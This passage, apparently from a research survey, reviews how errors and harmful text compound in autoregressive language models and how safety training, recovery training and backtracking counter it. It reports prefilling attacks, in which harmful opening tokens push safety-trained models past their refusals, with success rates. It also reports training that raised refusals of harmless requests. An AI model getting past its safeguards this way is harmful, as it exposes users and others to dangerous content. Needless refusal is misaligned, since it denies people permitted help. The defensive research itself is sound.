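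More repetition doesn't always have a stronger effect. In *When More Becomes Less* (2026), when the test position was separate from the repeated block, the probability of the repeated word rose and then fell as the number of copies increased. When the copies were replaced with words of related meaning, the combined probability of the target word's synonyms reached between 0.10 and 0.32 in the four models tested. A subject can therefore carry forward without exact repetition, which matters because harmful text seldom repeats itself word for word.

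### The compounding-error argument

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that small errors doom any system that writes one token after another. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the best-known version to a paper of 2022. If each token has a probability e of being an error, independently of the others, the chance that a response of n tokens contains no error is

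(1 − e)^n

With e = 1% and n = 500, this is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, and the chance halves roughly every 70 tokens. With e = 0.1%, it halves roughly every 700 tokens, so a better model only delays the decline. LeCun applies the conclusion to harm as well as to facts. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes him telling an audience in September 2025 that such models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc."

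The algebra is correct, but the result depends on assuming that errors are independent. Suppose 10% of responses go badly wrong and have an error rate of 10% per token, while the other 90% contain no errors. The average error rate is still 1% per token, but 90% of responses are free of errors, not the 0.7% that the formula gives. Self-conditioning would cluster errors in a few responses like this, and the formula would then overestimate how many responses contain an error. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

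The argument also assumes that no error can be repaired. Miranda proposes to compare it with a model in which a response can go off track and come back. If it goes off track with probability e at each token and returns with probability r, the chance that it is on track after n tokens is

r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)^n

With e = 1% and r = 5%, this settles at 83% as the response gets longer. With r = 0, it reduces to LeCun's formula. Miranda has not yet published a test of which version fits real systems better. His proposal concerns systems with an outside checker, such as software that verifies mathematical proofs, and models may recover less often without one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that asking models to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback does not reliably improve accuracy and can reduce it.

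Two other papers question whether every token carries the same danger. The formal version of the argument in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) supposes that each prompt has a single correct response, whereas most requests have a huge number of acceptable ones. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) divides tokens into a few key ones, on which the rest of the text depends, and a large majority with a much lower error rate. With k key tokens among n, the chance of a correct response is

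(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

If a response has ten key tokens, each with a 5% chance of error, and the other tokens are almost never wrong, the chance of a correct response is about 60% at any length. If longer responses have more key tokens, that chance falls with length, and it falls exponentially unless the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text.

The formula can't predict the risk of harm until someone has measured e. A risk of 1 in 10,000 for a response of 500 tokens corresponds to an e of 1 in 5 million, while an e of 1% would make more than 99% of such responses harmful. The argument also assumes that errors are independent, as in the earlier example of the twenty sentences. It therefore leaves out any influence of one token on later errors and can't explain a cascade.

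The assumption that errors cannot be corrected is more realistic for harm than for most other faults. A model can correct a wrong sum three lines later, but someone who has read working instructions for a weapon still has them even if the model then apologises. A model that has turned towards harm can still reverse course before it has produced any.

### Exposure bias and recovery

An older concern, exposure bias, is that a model is trained to predict each token from text written by people, but during generation it predicts from its own earlier output, which may contain mistakes that did not appear in training. If these mistakes make the next tokens worse, and those make the following tokens worse again, quality should decline steadily along the text.

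He, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019, later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*), using a model trained on Wikipedia articles. They gave the model the first 20 words of an article, followed by a passage that either came from the article or was written by the model, and had it write 20 more words. If exposure bias builds up, the model should continue real text better than its own, and the difference should grow as the passage gets longer.

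The advantage was about 1% or less on automatic measures of quality and diversity. It did not generally grow as the passage went from 20 to 60 words, although on one measure of diversity it rose from 0.2% to 0.8%. Human raters judged quality without knowing which kind of passage came first, and they also found a difference of about 1%. They found a difference of about 3% in how well the continuation fitted what came before. Neither difference clearly grew with length.

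He et al. then deliberately damaged the real passages. Shuffling the words lowered one quality score by 6% to 10%, and replacing 30% of them with random words lowered it by about 10%. As the model continued writing after a shuffled passage, the quality of its text moved back towards normal. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it counteracts exposure bias.

These results are good evidence against a steady decline in the quality of prose, at least over a hundred words or so. We can learn much less from them about content, because the measures give high scores to text that resembles Wikipedia and reads well. A fluent paragraph that follows faithfully from a false claim could therefore score highly. He and colleagues also note that a model that ignored its context would easily pass their test.

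### Wrong first answers and the claims that follow

Even when a model's prose recovers, its content may not. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions for *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. The questions asked whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. On average, ChatGPT correctly answered 40% of the questions and GPT-4 only 17%.

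The models always went on to justify their wrong answers. GPT-4, for example, wrongly said that 9677 is not prime and then claimed that it equals 13 × 745. The researchers then asked the same model in a new session whether each supporting claim was true. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues call such claims snowballed hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes to fit an earlier error and can identify as false when asked about them separately.

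"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" attributes the first error to the limited computation a model can do before producing a single token. Testing whether a large number is prime takes many steps, but the model gives its answer first, so it has to guess. Its explanation then has to be consistent with the guess. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 hardly changed the results.

The questions were deliberately hard, so the error rates do not apply to ordinary use. The separate check was also easier than the original task, since dividing a number by 13 is simpler than deciding whether it is prime. Because all the claims were false, a model that generally tends to answer "No" would score well on the check. The experiment makes it plausible that the first answer caused the later claims, but it did not test this by changing the first answer.

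Sadi and colleagues took 111 answers in which a wrong fact came before further claims, replaced the first wrong fact with the correct one, and had the models continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, and the models gave the correct fact in only 2 of the 111 cases when asked for it separately. So the later errors depended on the text before them, but the correctness of that text made no detectable difference. Much of the improvement may have come from breaking off the original answer and writing a new ending.

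The questions in that experiment were about obscure facts, which helps explain why the models had so rarely learned the answers. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found more hidden knowledge in 18 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Between 16% and 47% of false answers came after a step at which the correct answer still had a probability of at least 20%, and this share rose with model size. Sampling a different token at that step could have started some of these answers correctly. But the prompts called for short answers, so the result concerns the first error more than what follows it.

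### Errors that raise the error rate

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in a task that needs neither special knowledge nor planning. The model gets a list of common words, each with a number attached. In every turn, it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, so an earlier mistake did not by itself make later turns count as wrong.

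Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best in the main test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on each turn also fell as the runs went on. This decline could be due to self-conditioning or to the growing length of the text. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

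Even with no errors in the history, some models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy at the same turn fell further when the history contained more errors, an effect called self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a correct history, but they too became less accurate as the share of errors rose, so greater size did not remove self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues relate this to large models' ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt; the wrong sums in the history serve as examples of incorrect addition.

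Of these experiments, this one gives the strongest evidence of cause and effect, because it changed only the errors in the history. In real runs, a difficult stretch can produce several errors in a row without any of them causing the next. For instance, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that a model doing software engineering makes a mistake in 3% of steps that follow a correct step and 40% of steps that follow a wrong one, but part of that gap may reflect how hard the tasks were.

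A simple recurrence shows how quickly such an influence could grow. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), the error probability at step t is a baseline q plus a constant c times the sum of all earlier error probabilities. The result is approximately

q_t = q × (1 + c)^(t−1)

With a baseline of 0.1% and c = 1%, the error probability is about 0.27% at step 100 and 14% at step 500. The paper presents this as an aid to intuition and doesn't fit it to data. Real growth must eventually slow, as it did in the repetition experiments.

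Xu and colleagues measured probabilities directly, but most studies record only whether a run succeeds, which can be misleading. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, points out that the share of runs without an error falls with length even if the error rate stays constant. He gave Qwen3-8B a task of 400 steps, each of which required it to process a record and increase a counter, and scored the two parts separately. In 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, the counter was never wrong. The model made more mistakes in recognising repeated records after step 200, but mostly because the later part of the task was harder.

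Serval then replaced one counter value in the model's earlier output with a number that was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong value and was still off by 10 when he checked up to 20 steps later. In a second set of runs, each new message began with a reminder of the true count, and the model returned to it within two steps every time. In the first set, the model repeated the mistake because it could read the count only in its own output. Neither result shows that one error causes new ones.

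### What reasoning changes

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. When Sinha and colleagues repeated their test with the reasoning versions of Qwen3, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. They offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards these models for succeeding at the task, which may weaken the tendency to continue whatever pattern the context contains. The software also deletes the working from earlier turns, so the model works out each answer from scratch. Deleting the history helped ordinary models too, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

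Reasoning before answering also helped in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. When they added "Let's think step by step" to each question, the models made no errors on the senator questions and got at most 10% of the prime number questions and at most 30% of the flight questions wrong. But a model can make a mistake in its reasoning and then build on it. In about 95% of the cases GPT-4 still got wrong, its explanation contained a claim it could identify as false when asked separately.

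*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a more recent test of a single open model, found almost no benefit from reasoning. The right answer to the test question was to drive, but the model chose to walk in 194 of 210 attempts. With reasoning switched on, it was wrong in 85% to 100% of attempts, depending on the prompt. Reasoning did help slightly, since nine of the ten correct answers came from attempts that used it. A single question is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, but it does show that extra reasoning does not always undo an early commitment.

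### From errors to harmful text

The best direct measurement of harmful text in this line of research comes from an older paper, *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which tested a Google language model on 10,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The model wrote 25 continuations of up to 100 tokens for each opening, and Perspective API scored the toxicity of the openings and continuations. The toxicity of the continuations closely followed that of the openings. By contrast, the second halves that people had originally written scored slightly lower for toxicity as the openings became more toxic.

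The contrast with people is weaker than it looks, as Du and colleagues mention, because many of the mild openings in this collection are the first halves of toxic sentences. The rise in the model's own toxicity does not depend on that contrast, but some of the rise could be due to subject matter alone, since toxic openings tend to be about different subjects from mild ones.

People also wrote these openings, so the experiment did not test how the model reacts to its own words. For a model without further training, this makes little difference, because the next-token probabilities depend only on the tokens in the context and not on who wrote them. But chat systems mark which text came from the user and which from the model, and training can teach a model to treat the two differently.

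The main reason for applying the results on errors to harmful text is that wrong sums, false claims and insults all affect later tokens through the same calculation, and the basic training objective favours a consistent continuation in each case. Harmful text may even be more likely than arithmetic mistakes to lead to more of the same, since people who write one hateful sentence often write another, while a column of wrong sums is rare in print. This difference is a conjecture, as none of these experiments compared the two in the same model.

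The sizes of the effects do not carry over, and many of the experiments measure something slightly different from a cascade. They ask whether one error leads to another. If the judge labels a response harmful as soon as it contains one harmful sentence, the chance of a harmless response is

(1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_n)

where h_t is the probability that sentence t is harmful, given that all the earlier sentences are harmless. What happens after the first harmful sentence does not appear in this formula. A model that writes ten more insults after the first one produces a worse response, but the number of harmful responses stays the same.

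A cascade depends on harmless text raising one of the h_t. The one-word answers in the snowballing experiment are a closer parallel to this than the wrong sums. "Sure" contains no dangerous information, just as "No" contains no false factorisation, but text that agrees with "Sure" will often supply what the user asked for. Safety training counters this by making a refusal likely, and its effect is strongest on the opening tokens.

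## Why do the first few tokens matter so much in safety-trained models, and can later ones correct them?

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and its refusals nearly always open with the same few words. In a test with 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a version of Google's Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable". Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) report these figures in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and argue that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. If a response opens in some other way, a shallowly aligned model continues much as it would have without safety training.

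### Giving an untrained model a refusal to continue

The same researchers tested the base versions of both models, which had no safety training. They supplied the first words of a refusal, let the model write the rest, and had GPT-4 judge the result. The table shows the share of harmful responses.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
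| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Each figure is the average future risk across the 330 requests after a particular opening. Starting the response with a five-word refusal brought the base models close to their safety-trained versions, which answered 0% and 2.1% of the requests harmfully with no opening supplied. Self-conditioning made the base models safer here, presumably because they had learned from ordinary text that someone who starts by refusing rarely goes on to help.

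It also gives safety training a shortcut. Training can make the model very likely to open with a refusal, and the base model already has the abilities needed to complete it.

### Measuring the change at each token

To find out whether real models take the shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each safety-trained model with its base model, one position at a time. If x is the request and y_<k is the response before token k, the divergence at position k is

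D_k = Σ p_safe(v | x, y_<k) × log[p_safe(v | x, y_<k) / p_base(v | x, y_<k)]

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. If the safety-trained model gives the refusal token 99% and the base model gives it 20%, the divergence is about 1.54, using natural logarithms. If the figures are 95% and 90%, it is about 0.02.

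The researchers compared the models on the same harmful answers, one for each of the 330 requests, written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused such requests. At position 20, for example, the safety-trained model and the base model have read the same 19 tokens of a harmful answer. If safety training had trained the model to start refusing at that point, it would give a refusal much more probability than the base model does, and the divergence between the two would be large. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones.

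Divergence doesn't measure how often responses end in harm, so the researchers also had the safety-trained models continue from the opening tokens of harmful answers. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, 42.1% of responses were harmful after five supplied tokens, 51.5% after ten, 56.1% after twenty and 57.0% after forty. The first five tokens accounted for most of the increase. The rate after forty tokens was not far below the 68.6% for the base model with no supplied tokens.

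These results explain how a model can pass ordinary safety tests and still have dangerous branches. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is

p(h | x) = p(h_1 | x) × p(the rest of h | x, h_1)

Training can make this product tiny by reducing only the first factor. If a model refuses from the first token 99.9% of the time, and its other openings lead to harmful responses 50% of the time, the prompt's overall risk is 0.05%, so a tester would need about 2,000 samples to see one harmful response. A harmful response that opens with something harmless, such as "Sure", is a cascade.

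The 50% figure is only a guess at the size of the effect, because the supplied openings came from another model. The unusual openings that a safety-trained model writes by chance may be either more or less dangerous than those.

A different experiment supports the importance of the opening without supplying any text. Further training on a harmless task can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. After Llama-2-7B-Chat learned to summarise dialogues, its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Qi and colleagues then repeated the training with a penalty for changing the next-token probabilities, strong for the first five tokens and weak for the rest. The rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries scored almost as well as those from training without the penalty (50.1 compared with 51.7). With a database task, the rate was 15.4% without the penalty and 3.2% with it. The evidence comes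 only from Llama, because Gemma lost almost none of its safety on these tasks with or without the penalty.

### Why training may stop at the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute the problem to the examples models learn from. People who write example responses for training do not start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores responses the model writes, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, the model gets almost no practice at recovering from a harmful start.

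Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that training would favour the opening even though the examples contain complete refusals. Autoregressive consistency is their name for a model's tendency to extend the response it has begun. Their formal assumption concerns harmful requests paired with either a refusal or a harmful answer. For every such pair and every ε above zero, there is a position t_c after which the base model is almost certain of each next token:

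p_base(y_t+1 | x, y_1, …, y_t) > 1 − ε for all t > t_c

Training on a token changes a model little if the model already gives that token a high probability. A model scores each possible token, then converts the scores into probabilities. When the training objective is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token, training pushes that token's score up with a strength of 1 − p. Suppose the base model gives a probability of 5% to each of the first five tokens of a refusal and 99% to each of the next 95. The push is 0.95 at each early token and 0.01 at each later one. That adds up to 4.75 for the first five tokens and 0.95 for the other 95, so the first five receive 83% of the total push.

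Theorem 2.1 turns this intuition into a bound. It starts from a base model that meets the assumption with ε = ε_0 and trains it with K steps of gradient descent. The objective can be supervised fine-tuning, which makes example refusals more likely, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which favours a refusal over a harmful answer to the same request. The theorem also assumes three limits that hold throughout training:

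- C limits how fast the token scores after position t_c change with the model's parameters.
- B limits the second derivative of the token probabilities after t_c.
- G limits the size of the gradient of the training objective.

Let ε_2 be the largest change that still counts as small, and let α be the larger of C/√2 and √(B/2). If the step size η satisfies

η ≤ (√(ε_0 + ε_2) − √ε_0) / (αKG)

then the next-token probabilities at every position after t_c end up within ε_2 of the base model's. The base model's willingness to continue a harmful answer therefore survives at those positions.

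The theorem does not fully explain shallow alignment. Lyu and colleagues assume but do not prove that the opening tokens change enough to produce refusals. The limit on the step size also caps the total amount of training, because K steps can move the parameters by at most ηKG. This cap restricts changes at the opening too, although less tightly, because probabilities there are further from 0 and 1.

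The probabilities that Lyu and colleagues measured were also far from the near-certainty that the theorem assumes. For 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, they recorded the probability that the base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 gave to each next token in the response. For both kinds of response, the average rose sharply after the opening and then levelled off. But they describe values of around 0.5 as high for ordinary language, and call the result a "soft" version of their assumption. With 0.5 in place of 0.99 in the example above, the 95 later tokens would supply a total push of 47.5, ten times that of the opening.

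The account may still be broadly right. At a later token, the probability can be split among several wordings of a refusal, so training on that token may teach the model more about which wording to use than about whether to refuse. The theorem does not cover this case because it deals with the probabilities of exact tokens.

### Training a model to turn back

If models lack practice at recovering, developers can supply it. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 training examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the model learned to refuse straight away. In the other half, it saw between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learned to write the refusal next, even if this broke off a sentence. The objective rewarded only the refusal, so the model did not learn to write the harmful opening:

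−log p(refusal | request, first k tokens of the harmful answer)

The training data also included ordinary requests with the original model's own answers, to keep its other behaviour stable. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses were harmful when it continued a harmful answer.

| Harmful tokens supplied | Before recovery training | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
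| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Later tokens can therefore correct a bad opening if the model has learned to do so. The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, as expected if the training affected those positions. Ordinary answers became slightly worse. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the model's win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

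Another test was closer to normal use because the model wrote its own openings. The researchers varied the temperature and other sampling settings, which sometimes leads a model away from its usual refusal. The rate of harmful responses fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on the same 330 requests. Some of this improvement may come from stronger refusals at the first token, since half of the training cases taught that.

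Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on refusals alone, and separately on recovery examples, in which a refusal follows 50 tokens of a harmful answer. When the models had to continue from 25 harmful tokens, the harmful rate was 75.3% with plain refusals and 3.8% with recovery examples, so the improvement did not come from more practice at refusing. The recovery examples protected less well after longer harmful openings, and the harmful rate rose to 9.0% after 50 tokens and 20.9% after 100. Lyu and colleagues also found that people can exploit autoregressive consistency later in a response, where recovery training on openings is less effective.

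### Starting again

A model that begins a harmful response and then corrects itself still leaves the harmful opening in its output. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to discard that opening. The model can write a special reset token at any point and then begin a new response. The software deletes everything up to and including the token before returning the response to the user. The deleted text stays in the model's context while it writes the replacement, which may help it avoid the same mistake. The researchers suggest that recognising a partly written response as unsafe may be easier than preventing every unsafe response in advance.

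The training had two stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model saw the beginning of an unsafe response and learned to write the reset token followed by a safe response. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, chose beginnings that were already recognisably unsafe. As in recovery training, the model did not learn to write the unsafe part.
2. In DPO, the model learned to prefer an unsafe beginning with a reset and a safe replacement over the complete unsafe response. To discourage needless resets, it also learned to prefer a safe response over one that broke off and restarted with an unsafe answer.

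The researchers compared these models with others trained in the same two stages on the same data but without resets. On 1,033 prompts from four safety tests, the rate of harmful responses for Llama-3-8B was 5.2% without resets and 1.5% with them. For Gemma-2-2B, it was 10.8% without resets and 6.1% with them. (The paper's abstract gives 6.1% for Llama without resets.) Llama Guard 2 judged the responses and had also helped to choose the training data. A model that had learned to avoid what this classifier flags, rather than harmful text in general, would look safer than it was.

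Learning to imitate resets had little effect by itself. After the first stage, Llama reset only 0.2% of its responses to the safety prompts, and its harmful rate was 4.8%. After DPO, it reset 49.9% of them. Many of these resets were probably unnecessary, since the comparison model gave harmful answers to about 5% of the same prompts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models sometimes discard a safe beginning. In one published example, the model wrote "Sure," then reset and asked the user to explain the request in a non-violent way. The discarded text was harmless, but the response would likely have become harmful.

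On the safety prompts, resets would make users wait about one second longer for the first usable token, and they reduced the system's useful output per second by about 12%. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown and kept a similar level of safety. On ordinary requests, the models almost never reset. Llama scored 7.12 with resets and 6.68 without on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation scored out of ten. Gemma scored 4.96 with resets and 5.20 without, so neither model shows a large loss of quality.

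Resets can also bring future risk back down after harmful text has appeared, if the judge sees only the final version. This works only if the reader has not seen the deleted text, so a chat service that shows each token immediately would have to hold some text back.

Restarting is also wasteful when only one sentence in a long answer is unsafe. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) proposes going back to where the problem began and replacing only the unsafe passage. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) has the model output the type of violation and then how far to go back.

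### Changes that reach past the opening

Two papers from late 2026 report that their training changes models well beyond the first few tokens. In both, the model writes about the safety of a request before answering it.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) first trained reasoning models to imitate 100 examples of assessing a request, identifying any harmful intent and explaining a refusal. They then used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that recognised the danger, harmless content throughout, agreement between the reasoning and the answer, and useful advice. The trained models' divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the response on safety data and low on general data, which Sun and colleagues interpret as deep alignment.

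But divergence measures only how much the probabilities have changed, and a change of style could also make it large. A model that has learned to write a safety assessment instead of a solution will differ from its base model throughout the assessment. Qi and colleagues measured divergence on harmful answers, so a large value at a late token could reflect a shift away from harmful text. Sun and colleagues describe their text only as responses in a safety dataset. If these are mostly safe responses, the divergence has little to do with recovery.

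Their other results do show that the reasoning changed. When reinforcement learning rewarded only a safe response, 98.75% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers on one test were safe, but its reasoning scored 27.25% for safety. With the four separate rewards, the figures were 98.88% and 77.92%. The model also did well on disguised harmful requests, but it wrote its own openings in those tests, so they do not measure how well it recovers from a bad one. The training also raised the model's refusal rate for harmless requests across three tests from about 5% to about 22%.

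*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately keeps the decision about how to respond in one place, before the reply. The model writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a label, such as "comply" or "refuse", and then the reply. In one version of the training, a simple rule rewards the model when the label matches the known nature of the conversation. Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe replies, averaged over five tests with harmful conversations, rose from 59.9% to 90.4%, but its refusals of harmless requests on one test also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4%.

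Ma and colleagues compared the model before and after this training, under the same instructions. The divergence between the two versions was spread over the assessment phase, peaked near the position of the label and then faded. Unlike the original work on shallow alignment, this comparison started from a model that already had safety training. The position of the peak is also uncertain, because the researchers measured divergence on a reply written without the special instructions. Such a reply would normally contain no assessment or label. They took the label's position from other responses, which the models had written with those instructions.

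Their direct tests are more informative. In 104 harmful conversations, the researchers replaced the model's assessment and label and let it write only the reply. When the label was "refuse", even the models without the new training always replied safely. When it was "comply", those models gave far fewer safe replies, while the models with the new training gave many more than they did. The new training had therefore changed how the models replied as well as which label they chose.

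The researchers then supplied a "refuse" label followed by the first tokens of a harmful reply. Before training, a handful of these tokens removed most of the label's protection. After training, Llama resisted short harmful openings well and lost its protection only gradually, but Qwen3-8B improved only slightly. The method gave Llama some ability to recover, while in Qwen3-8B it mostly changed where the decision occurs.

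Moving the decision can still make harm less likely when a model writes the whole response itself. Ma and colleagues had each model write 1,248 responses to direct harmful requests, under various sampling settings. Before the new training, Llama occasionally switched from "refuse" to "comply". About two-thirds of the replies after a switch were harmful, compared with almost none after "refuse". After the new training, the models almost never switched.

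## Does the risk rise gradually or jump at single tokens?

Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses more often when it had to continue from more tokens of a harmful answer. This trend is an average over 330 requests, and an average can rise smoothly even if each response jumps from safe to dangerous at a single token, because the jumps come at different places in different responses. To see whether the risk in one response rises gradually or jumps, researchers have to follow it token by token. They have done this for exam questions, maths problems and short stories, but hardly at all for harmful text.

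### Resampling a response at every token

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for forking tokens, which are tokens whose choice sharply changes how likely each final outcome is.

1. The model writes one response by greedy decoding. This is the base path. At every position, the researchers record the probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
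2. They return to each position, keep the text before it, and insert each token that had a probability of at least 5%. The model then writes 30 continuations for each inserted token.
3. A second model, Google's Gemini Flash, extracts the final answer from every continuation.
4. The researchers combine the answers at each position, giving more weight to the likelier inserted tokens.

The result is an outcome distribution for every position, such as 60% for answer A and 40% for answer B. If the outcomes were "harmful" and "harmless", the method would estimate future risk:

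R_k ≈ Σ p(w | prompt, first k tokens) × (share of harmful continuations after w)

where the sum runs over the inserted tokens w. The paper also weights each continuation by its own probability. Taken literally, this counts likely continuations twice, since sampling already favours them.

The procedure uses about a million tokens per response, which cost about $2 with GPT-3.5, so the researchers limited themselves to 30 responses for each of seven tasks.

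### Separating jumps from noise

With 30 continuations and a true share of 50%, the estimated share is typically off by about 9 percentage points, so the curve fluctuates even where the true share stays the same. Bigelow and colleagues used change-point detection to find the real breaks. They first reduced each outcome distribution to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the response. A statistical model then divided the resulting series into segments, each with its own level and slope, and estimated the probability that the series contained at least one break. They counted a response as having a change point if this probability was above 90%. A steady rise fits a single sloping segment, so it doesn't count as a jump.

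Their survival analysis measures how easily the model could have left the base path. At each position, they compared the outcomes after every inserted token with the outcomes after the original token. The hazard h_t is the total probability of the tokens that led to a very different distribution. In standard survival analysis, the chance of reaching the end of a response of T tokens without such a change is

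S = (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_T)

If the hazard is 2% at each of 80 positions, S is about 20%. For their main results, the researchers required a distance of at least 0.6, or a shift of about 42 percentage points when only two outcomes are possible.

| Task | Responses with a change point | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (yes-or-no puzzles) | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of names) | 63% | 0.30 |
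| AQuA (multiple-choice maths) | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k (maths word problems) | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze (stories with one of two given endings) | 7% | 0.27 |

Across the seven tasks, an average of 29% of responses contained a change point. In one example, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia". Nearly all continuations after that ended with Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. Inserting "Robin" at that position instead completely changed the outcomes.

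Some forks came at tokens with little meaning, including spaces and punctuation marks. In a maths problem whose correct answer was 21, the most common final answer was $3,528 if the next token was an opening bracket and $504 if it was the word "by". The text before the fork was identical in both cases, so the difference came from the token and what it led the model to write next.

Other jumps are less surprising. In a physics question, the outcomes settled when the model wrote the first digit of its answer, choosing "9" (54%) over "8" (29%). Three of the tasks had many change points near the end of the response, and some of these may also be places where the model wrote its answer. The equivalent in a harmful response would be a jump in risk at the first dangerous instruction, where a boundary detector would also catch it.

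### Small drops and large jumps

The CoinFlip responses had no change points, yet their average survival rate was only 0.20. This can happen because the base path always follows the most likely token. Suppose the risk at some position is 5% because one token with a 5% probability leads to certain harm and all the others lead to none. If the model picks one of the others, the risk falls from 5% to zero, which is barely visible on a graph. If it picks the dangerous token, the risk jumps to 100%. The small, likely drop has to balance the large, unlikely rise because risk doesn't change on average from one token to the next.

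The risk curve along a greedy response can therefore look smooth even when choosing a different token would make the risk jump sharply. This matters especially for rare harms. To find the forks that lead to them, researchers would have to start from a response that ended in harm and include tokens with probabilities below 5%, because a single 1% token can account for half of a 2% risk.

### Stable stretches between the forks

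Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, examined how much of the fluctuation in these curves is real. For two questions, they sampled 1,000 continuations per position instead of a few dozen. The curves became smooth almost everywhere, with long stretches that were flat or drifted slowly, and only a few sharp changes remained.

They also split the samples into separate groups and compared the groups' estimates. If the differences were pure sampling noise, they should shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples in each group. That is a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot, and the measured slope was −0.49. So most of the small bumps in a curve estimated from few samples are sampling noise and don't show the model's likely answer changing at every word.

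This pattern allows estimates that take less computation. The researchers first look for breaks in the curve. They then pool the answers from neighbouring positions, giving more weight to closer ones, but never pool across a break. They choose the method's settings by testing how well each option predicts samples that were set aside.

The researchers tested smoothing on 100 MMLU questions with two 8-billion-parameter models. They resampled one model at every token and the other, a reasoning model, at every sentence. For the first model, with measurements at every fourth token, 5 samples with smoothing were as good as 25 without it, and 30 with smoothing were as good as about 100 without it. With 100 samples, smoothing no longer helped. They estimate that, overall, smoothing makes sampling about four times as efficient without making forks harder to locate.

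The method works least well at the largest forks. Where the distribution shifted by at least 20 percentage points, the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones. With 30 samples per position, the error near forks was also more than twice as large when the researchers measured every 16 tokens as when they measured every four. The method's 90% intervals were too narrow, containing the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time on the questions used to develop it. Large forks would matter most in a study of harmful text, so researchers would probably have to take extra samples around them.

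### Why the outcome can change so suddenly

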